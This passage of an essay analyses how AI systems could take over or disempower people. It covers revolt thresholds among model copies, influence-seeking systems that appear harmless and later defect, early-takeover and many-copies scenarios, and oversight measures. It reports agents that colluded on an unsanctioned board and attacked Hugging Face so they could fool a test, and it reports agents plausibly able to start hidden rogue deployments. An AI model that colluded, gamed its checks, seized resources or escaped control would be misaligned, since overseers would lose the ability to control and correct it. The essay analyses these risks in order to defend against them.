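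| This system joins | −176 | 880 |

Obedience and revolt are both stable outcomes, because an AI system gains nothing by rebelling if it expects the others to obey, or by obeying if it expects them to revolt.

The threshold also depends on how the winners would treat a system that had stayed out. If they gave it nearly as much as they gave one another, so that *b* was 900, joining would be the better choice only when *p* was above 75%, and many systems would prefer to let others take the risk. If they punished it as severely as people punish a failed rebel, so that *b* was −200, the threshold would fall to 20%.

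Increasing the penalty for failure to 2,000 would raise the threshold from 25% to 70%. But people can impose the penalty only if they win, so even a very large one would not deter anyone who is nearly certain of success.

### How one changed threshold decides whether a revolt spreads

In his 1978 paper on threshold models of collective behaviour, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example of how a revolt spreads. A hundred people stand in a square. Each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all hundred are rioting.

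If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The crowd's average threshold rises by only a hundredth, and someone who interviewed everyone in both crowds beforehand would find them almost identical.

Copies of one AI model would probably have very similar thresholds. Suppose there are 100 copies with the payoffs in the factory example, and the chance of a successful takeover equals the share that join. Each would then join once about 25 others had. A revolt by 10 copies would attract no others, but one by 30 would bring in the other 70 at once. The police could watch the riot grow in Granovetter's first crowd, but anyone monitoring the copies would see either a small failed revolt or a complete one. They could therefore learn little from a record of small failures about how close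 a complete revolt was.

Christiano's account of what could set off a takeover fits this model well. A war makes it harder for people to notice and respond to problems, so any given number of rebels is more likely to succeed. If 40 of the 100 copies were then certain to win, and the chance for a smaller group were still proportional to its size, the threshold would fall from 25 to 10. Disorder can also spread by itself, because each system that misbehaves makes it look more plausible that people are losing control, which draws in more systems. AI systems could also signal to one another that it was time to act. Copies might not need a signal, since each could expect the others to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

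He added that obedience becomes less stable as a joint takeover becomes easier. Broad deployment makes a takeover easier because a smaller share of the systems would have to take part for it to succeed.

A listener asked whether AI systems might take over a single country first, such as North Korea. Christiano said it depended on what the systems wanted. Those that would be satisfied with controlling their own computer for 30 seconds would misbehave early and locally, which he called a great source of evidence. He would be surprised if AI systems took over a whole country and that served as a warning to the rest.

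### The correlated automation failure

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar collapse, involving AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training and look harmless at first, because that would help it gain influence. If people gave more power to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to get it.

People would try to find and remove AI systems that seek influence, a defence that Christiano compared to an immune system. It works only while the defenders understand more than the systems they are looking for. If those systems outthink people, AI has to run the defence, and the AI systems that run it may come to seek influence for the same reasons.

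Some automated systems would fail along the way. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an AI law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to shut it down. People would fix these problems, but eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Systems that had behaved well to gain influence would then have more to gain from the chaos after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

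Christiano thought the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, their failures would create conditions that other systems hadn't been trained for, and those would fail too. Frightened people would also make mistakes. Some of these systems would only be malfunctioning, whereas every system in the coordination game chooses to rebel. But an accidental failure could start a deliberate takeover, because a system waiting for its chance would benefit from the disorder whatever had caused it. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this would leave people with powerful systems they couldn't get rid of.

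He also described a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines.

### Would powerful systems have too much to lose?

One reader of the 2019 essay objected that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have good reason to watch one another and make society more robust. For comparison, humanity might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate or bind themselves to a deal.

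Another reader responded with the example of China's warlord era. After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, the central government lost control of much of the country, and many military commanders took power in their own regions without any grand agreement. This reader thinks world leaders today, especially in rich democracies, hold back because most of them can't see what a coup would get them that they don't already have.

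The formula for joining a takeover can express both comparisons, here with invented figures. Suppose a successful coup would leave a world leader with 1,000, and a failed coup would leave the leader with −200. The leader already has 900 and will keep it even if other leaders launch coups, so a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 92%. Now suppose a commander serves a collapsing government. A successful revolt would again bring 1,000, but loyalty brings only 100, and failure would leave the commander with −50 because the government is too weak to punish anyone properly. A revolt is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above about 14%. On this account, the two cases differ mainly in how much obedience is worth, and leaders and commanders may be equally bad at coordinating.

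Most AI systems would be closer to the commander if their goal is lasting influence. Developers replace models every few months, so a system that obeys will probably lose its position soon, however important its work is. The objection is stronger for a system whose only goal is a good score on today's task, since honest work already achieves most of that goal.

Neither comparison accounts for how similar copies of a model are. The warlords wanted different things and spent years fighting one another. Copies of a model that cared about some outcome in the world would all want the same outcome, so they would have much less to fight over. If each copy cared only about its own reward, the copies could be rivals. On the whole, the warlord era is the better guide to how control might collapse, but copies could probably work together afterwards more easily than the warlords did.

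Similarity between AI systems can also protect people. If a model is loyal, all its copies are too, and disorder will not make them revolt. Suppose each of ten different models has a 10% chance of being willing to join a takeover. If these chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model is willing, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten are. If all ten are the same model, both chances are 10%. A mixture of models would therefore bring more small incidents and far fewer complete failures if the models were independent, but the research on shared errors gives reason to doubt that they would be.

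### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI agents acted together without permission when they attacked Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

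The agents wanted passing scores on the test, not control of anything important to people, but flaws in the test had left many of them with tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. After studying the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test calculated scores, so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

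METR counted 533 agents that were active on the message board during this attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them soon joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Tieman and Markou note that refusals were rare. Christiano had expected other AI systems to oppose one that misbehaved or to alert people to it, but most of these agents took part. However, nobody had assigned them to monitor one another, so the incident isn't a test of AI monitors.

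The agents said they joined mainly because they thought the group's work on cheating would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own task, because the attempt would give the others information. The formula for joining a takeover includes only each system's own payoff. A system that also cares about its peers could join at a lower chance of success than the formula implies.

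Most of the agents appear to have been copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, identifies it as an unreleased OpenAI model and estimates that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The incident is therefore much better evidence for the worry about copies than for the idea that systems from rival companies would join forces.

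The agents also sometimes duplicated work or quarrelled over shared resources, and METR found it hard to tell how much their coordination helped. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main organisers. By the end of the week, the agents had not found a general way to fool the test, but they had reached some milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached.

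### Who checks the monitors

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents. They could not read them all, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. For the analysis they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They noticed that in some cases it had overlooked evidence of tampering. They thought this was mostly because the behaviour was complicated and hard to follow, and they had no evidence that the model was protecting anyone. Although the investigation was independent, it had to depend on AI to examine AI misconduct, and it used a model made by the company under investigation.

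METR also reviewed how Anthropic assesses its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The report described a largely automated system that monitors how staff use the models, and it included Claude's review of the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version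 of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their judgment will become less reassuring as the models improve, unless the monitoring improves too.

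## Whether takeover needs broad deployment

If METR is right that today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a large jump in ability could make AI dangerous before it runs many warehouses, courts or armies. Christiano argues that AI systems get their power from the work people hand over to them. Some researchers think a system could take control without much of that work. Others think people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. These views differ on whether people must deploy AI widely first, whether AI must seek control, and whether anyone would see the danger coming.

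### Takeover from inside a laboratory

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that takeover could come early, because an AI system far more capable than people would find a way to win from almost any starting point. In their illustrative story, an AI system escapes from the company that built it, gets money and human helpers over the internet, and releases an engineered virus. They don't predict this particular route, but they are confident that such a system would win, just as someone playing chess against a much stronger program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

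Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* explains why people might have little time to react. One bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the possible explanations, weighted by how likely each one is. Twenty answers could therefore pick out one explanation from about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) equally likely ones. Human scientists usually need far more data than this, and Yudkowsky expects a much more capable system to need less than they do.

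But the arithmetic only sets a limit, and answers help only if they are relevant to the question. If nobody has ever made a certain virus, the published research may not contain the facts that determine how it would spread. An AI system would then have to run experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster. Much of the disagreement about early takeover is about how far thinking can replace experiments.

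Carlsmith raises a broader doubt about the common argument that AI could control the fate of humans by being more intelligent, as humans control the fate of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts the turning point inside an AI company. The company automates its own research until people can barely follow it, and its AI system then designs a successor to serve the system's own aims. In one ending, the company continues despite warning signs. Governments and businesses deploy the successor widely, robots build a new economy, and AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

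Broad deployment does happen in that ending, but only after people have lost their best chance to stop the AI system. The system needs electricity and working computers, so if it killed everyone before robots could maintain the power stations, it would soon shut down. People could therefore lose their best chance to stop an AI system while it is still inside a laboratory, even if it then depends on them for years.

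Christiano doubts that such a capable system would be the first dangerous one. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that before any AI system could overpower people with exotic new technology, other AI systems would have either transformed human research or killed people by more ordinary means. But in 2019, replying to readers of *What failure looks like*, he had conceded that the period in which people could no longer steer society might be brief, because he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technological progress. He suggested that about a year might pass between things going wrong and an outright robot takeover. He wrote about the earlier period because he thought it contained the last chances to avoid disaster.

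### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether AI becomes able to take over from inside a laboratory before it is broadly deployed depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that AI companies would take 12 years to build a system with that ability without AI's help, and that broad deployment will take 8 years because factories, courts and regulators change slowly. Broad deployment would then come first. If AI doubles the pace of research but not of adoption, the companies would build the system in 6 years, before broad deployment. If AI makes research only 1.4 times as fast, they would build it in about 8.6 years, shortly after broad deployment.

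The 12 and 8 years are invented, but both speeds come from a METR investigation. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the test scores.

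METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

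Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a broad index of model ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Models trained to reason at length arrived at roughly the same time, well before AI led much research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The new acceleration would therefore come on top of most of the earlier one.

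Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company published the figure alongside three measures of the pace of AI development. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how fast AI development is moving, because Claude might have led work that wasn't holding up anything else.

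Even if AI makes researchers much faster, progress speeds up by less, because they still have to wait for computers to run experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 40 days of waiting. If AI makes the other work five times as fast, the project takes 40 + 60/5 = 52 days, so progress is about 1.9 times as fast. If AI makes that work 40 times as fast, the project still takes 41.5 days, and progress is only about 2.4 times as fast.

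Researchers disagree about how much productivity would have to rise to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a far smaller gain would be enough, and guesses that a fivefold increase in the speed of human work would suffice.

AI has improved quickly at some parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had largely mastered the test fifteen months later.

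AI agents did much worse at inventing a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find an improvement to AI training as good as one human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains. This early result covers a single method, and AI companies' unreleased models may do better, but it is evidence against the idea that AI could already run AI research without people.

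Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its own successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if research is getting harder, because AI might then be doing a lot just to keep progress steady. But the October report deserves more weight because it is based on a measurement rather than a remark in an interview.

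AI systems can also pose a risk inside the company that develops them, before anyone outside uses them. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. Many early-takeover scenarios begin with a step like this. To take over, however, the agents would still have to stay hidden, get more computing power and overcome everyone who tried to stop them.

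In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The evidence so far suggests that the period of broad deployment could be short, but not that AI could skip it.

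### Hundreds of millions of copies

An AI system might not need to be far more capable than people to take over if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked only whether AI systems could overthrow humanity, not whether they would want to.

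Karnofsky imagined that the first AI system able to do any job a person can do remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training could run a great many copies on the same machines. He relied on estimates by Cotra, under which training takes about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the number of copies that could each run for a year is

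10<sup>30</sup> / (10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 320 million

That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky suggested imagining a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thought people should worry about them even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

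People could try to switch off the servers, so the copies would first need what Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories safely. They might pay or threaten people to rent one for them, break into a company's servers while appearing to still do their jobs, or make a deal with a government. From there they could build weapons or take over existing ones.

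Karnofsky expected people to deploy AI throughout the economy by default, which would make takeover easier, but he didn't think takeover strictly required it. He even thought a world with few AI systems could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single system could copy itself with little competition for server space. This is questionable, because a society that did not yet rely on AI could shut down whole data centres with much less disruption, and its police and army would still work.

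A published reply to Karnofsky argued that his scenario left out politics and management. At 2021 prices, 10<sup>30</sup> calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing gets cheaper, but a project near this scale would probably involve a government, which might want the copies for weapons and surveillance more than for general research. Someone would also have to organise hundreds of millions of new workers, and many of their inventions would need factories, physical tests and approval from regulators. The developer might have only six months to two years before its rivals caught up.

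These difficulties would slow the copies down, but according to the reply, takeover is still plausible and doesn't require such enormous numbers. Rivalry between countries could make one of Karnofsky's steps easier. Governments that feared sabotage might build isolated, heavily protected AI research sites with their own power supply, which would serve an AI system well as headquarters. A country losing the race might also rush to build its own system, with little attention to safety.

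Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people could rely on them, since populations can go from peace to revolt quickly once they see a chance of success. Chin gives Chile in 1973 as a precedent for a sudden loss of control. In March that year, President Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44%, and in September the army overthrew him. But the Chilean army already had weapons and bases all over the country, so the coup is a better precedent for a takeover after broad deployment than for one that begins with a few systems in a laboratory.

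### Loss of control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims about how this might happen:

1. People influence large social systems, such as economies and governments. These mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without meaning to, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
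3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system make others worse. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law in its favour and then become wealthier still.
6. If enough systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events. They might even struggle to feed themselves.

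Wages are the clearest example. Businesses serve ordinary people because ordinary people have money to spend, and most of them earn it because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes by default to whoever owns the AI, and businesses have less reason to make what everyone else needs.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, which have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. This gave rulers a reason to educate people and listen to them. A government that funded itself with taxes from AI companies and defended itself with machines would have less reason to do either. Countries with large oil revenues are a partial comparison, and some of them neglect their citizens' wishes. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government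 has another source of money.

The result could be mild at first. People could grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. People might not stop the first stage from becoming the second, because companies would profit from replacing workers and could use those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

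None of this requires a misaligned AI system. Each system might do exactly what its owner asks, and the owners might compete as the two delivery companies did. Jedlička's criticism that gradual scenarios leave out people who resist is relevant here, because people would have many years to organise.

A reader of Christiano's 2019 essay raised a different objection, that a partial loss of control would not last. If AI systems largely did what people wanted, people could use them to reverse unwelcome changes, and if people could no longer reverse anything, they would soon lose nearly all control. The objection is strong where people agree on what has gone wrong, but weaker where they are competing, because a system that does what one company wants won't necessarily help that company's customers or rivals. The objection therefore depends on whether such systems would make it easier for people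 to reach and enforce agreements, or mainly make each side better at getting its own way.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a broader account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her example, AI worsens manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic instability over many years. People lose trust in one another and their institutions, and then can't cope with a major attack that a healthier society might have survived. People would notice most of the individual harms but could easily miss how much weaker society had become overall. A human attacker could cause the final shock, so this kind of catastrophe doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own.

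Chin treats the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for this kind of failure, because automated trading spread over years and the market then collapsed in minutes. The comparison helps explain how a slow change can lead to a sudden disaster. It is less helpful for judging whether the damage would last, since share prices recovered the same afternoon.

### Workers' share of income

The wage mechanism is easier to test than most claims about AI takeover. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing goods and services. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year that this share is below half since records began in 1929.

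Kulveit and colleagues cite a US labour share of around 60%, which had been fairly stable for over a century. Unlike the 49.6% figure for employee compensation, the labour share includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the gap between the two figures is not a fall of ten percentage points.

Employee compensation had also fallen as a share of gross domestic income long before AI could do much office work, from a peak of about 58% around 1970 to roughly 53% by 2019. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, among other causes. AI could have contributed to the latest fall without replacing any workers, because high profits from selling chips and computing power also reduce workers' share.

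Workers can get a smaller share of the economy's income and still earn more. If the economy grows by 4% while their share falls from 50% to 49%, their total pay rises by about 1.9%. That pattern would fit relative disempowerment, but also an ordinary investment boom. Better evidence for the mechanism would be a fall in pay concentrated in jobs that AI has taken over, followed by a fall in household spending as a share of output. In the US, that share has been fairly stable at around 70%.

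Even rising wages would not rule out the mechanism. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people's remaining work becomes more valuable, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Neither a low figure in one quarter nor several good years for workers would therefore be strong evidence about whether their account is right.

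### What broad deployment adds

Christiano's main argument depends on broad deployment, because such deployment would let AI systems take over even if they were only moderately more capable than people. But deployment would not have to be complete. Christiano wrote in 2019 that failure would probably come before AI could defeat a united humanity in open war, since there are easier ways to fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Karnofsky, think broad deployment would make takeover easier but isn't necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares think exceptional ability could make up for its absence, while Karnofsky thinks large numbers of AI systems could. Carlsmith's position is between theirs and the gradual accounts. His argument concerns systems that people have deployed and whose attempts to gain power add up to a catastrophe, but it doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability or on AI running most essential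 work. Broad deployment matters most in the gradual accounts. Kulveit and colleagues see it as almost all of the harm, because people lose their influence as AI takes over their roles.

More than one of these accounts could be true. People whose governments no longer listened to them would find it harder to organise against a takeover, and an early takeover would cut short a gradual loss of control.

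Early takeover would become more likely if progress inside AI companies kept speeding up while other businesses adopted AI slowly, or if AI could regularly design working drugs or machines with very few experiments. Karnofsky's route would look more realistic if investigators found agents renting their own servers or paying people to help them. Christiano's argument would gain support if the same models behaved worse as people gave them more control over monitoring and infrastructure.

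The best evidence for gradual disempowerment would be a fall in people's income share, spending and political influence while audits found that AI systems were doing what their owners asked. A year without incidents would provide little evidence for one takeover account over another, because in all of them capable AI systems could behave well until they were ready to act.

| Account | Must people deploy AI widely first? | Must AI want control? | Would people see it coming? | What broad deployment adds |
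|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's main argument | Yes, though not completely | Yes | They would see the dependence, but perhaps not the takeover | A necessary condition |
| Early takeover (Yudkowsky and Soares, *AI 2027*) | No | Yes | Perhaps only the AI company would, and too late | Makes takeover easier, and lets AI survive without people |
| Many copies (Karnofsky) | No, but it is likely | Yes | They would see some signs, but a revolt could spread quickly | Makes takeover easier |
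| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, but they might fail to agree on a response | Almost the whole of the harm |
| Accumulating harms (Kasirzadeh) | Yes | No | They would see the separate harms, but might miss the total | A necessary condition and much of the harm |

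## Ways to keep people able to intervene

Most proposals for protecting people from misaligned AI systems aim to keep at least one premise of Christiano's argument from coming true. They differ most in how well they would work if a system tried to get around them.

### Waiting until AI systems can be trusted

In the good futures Christiano describes, people hand over critical work late: "you wait until you are ready". Waiting would delay when the first premise becomes true, and it need not apply to every domain. AI systems would need electricity, communications and probably weapons to hold on to power against people trying to take it back. A society could keep AI from controlling these and still use it for other work, such as planning delivery routes.

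Delaying the use of AI in some essential work means slower repairs, higher bills or, for an army, a worse chance of winning. The delay would also not fully separate that work from AI, because a power station with no AI in its control room may still run on software that AI wrote.

The United States and China, though rivals, have accepted a limit of this kind for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, though neither country has a good way to check what the other does.

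Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend more broadly, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But they also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations were evidently already using them for higher-risk work when the advice appeared.

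The agencies suggest giving an agent little access at first and extending it step by step. This is a good way to find incompetent agents, but a misaligned one could pass every stage by waiting to act until it had enough access to succeed. There is also no agreed test of when an AI system is ready, so a delay may end only because a competitor has gone ahead.

### Keeping a way to work without AI

Fallbacks counter the fourth premise, that AI runs the infrastructure everyone needs, and good evidence shows they can work. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

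In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, a programme to help essential services survive a cyber conflict. It asks operators to plan for a crisis in which telecommunications, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). CISA also wants them to practise operating manually, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

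A July guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners explains how an operator can prepare to cut its vital systems off from other networks. The operator first works out which customers can't do without the service and how much they need, for example in megawatts. It then finds every connection between its vital systems and other networks, builds points where staff can physically cut them, and practises cutting them all, because a test of only some systems could miss a hidden dependency. Staff also keep a paper copy of the plan.

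The guide is about hackers, but cutting those connections would also cut off an AI system that runs in a distant data centre, though not one installed inside the plant. Isolation also creates risks, because machines miss security updates and staff have to bring data in on removable drives, which can carry malicious software. Operators also have to pay for separate equipment and regular tests, and CI Fortify is not binding.

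A fallback requires much less manual capacity if it serves the most important customers first. After five years, the delivery company in the earlier example could plan only 16% of its deliveries by hand. If 10% of its deliveries went to hospitals, pharmacies and food shops, it could still serve all of them. By the seventh year its planners could handle only about 8%, so it would need to train new ones before then.

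### Limits on AI in industrial plants

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the signals on a road. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published in December by nine agencies from seven countries, concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. It also advises operators to limit AI's direct control unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

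The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before the plant goes back to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should also insist on being able to disable AI features built into equipment. Staff should practise checking the AI's output against a separate gauge or their own senses, which would also help preserve their skills.

One recommendation that would work whatever the AI's aims is for a plant to send its data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. The system can then suggest closing a valve but can't close it without persuading somebody to do so. This arrangement is slower because a person or a simpler machine has to carry out the suggestion.

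All of this is voluntary, and there is little public evidence of how many plants follow it. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for such plants.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has gone further by putting human oversight into law. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements would work against the second and third premises by preserving some human understanding and monitoring.

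Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

No company has to comply yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready.

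The oversight rule also covers less essential work than its wording might suggest. In infrastructure, it applies to AI meant as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway". An AI system that only decides how to run a power station cheaply would probably fall outside the rule, even if the station came to depend on it. The Act exempts military AI altogether.

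*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on developers and paying too little attention to how a system's design and setting cause over-reliance. A developer can warn users not to trust a system too much, but the users' employer decides whether they must make ten approvals a day or a thousand.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Article 14 assumes that people who can override a machine will usually do so when it is wrong. Psychologists have tested this for decades, with discouraging results. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave student volunteers a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the volunteers using it caught the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed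 it about two thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
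|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This was a small laboratory study, and nobody's health depended on the answers. But approving an AI system's work could be harder in one respect, because a good system makes few mistakes and people are bad at spotting rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

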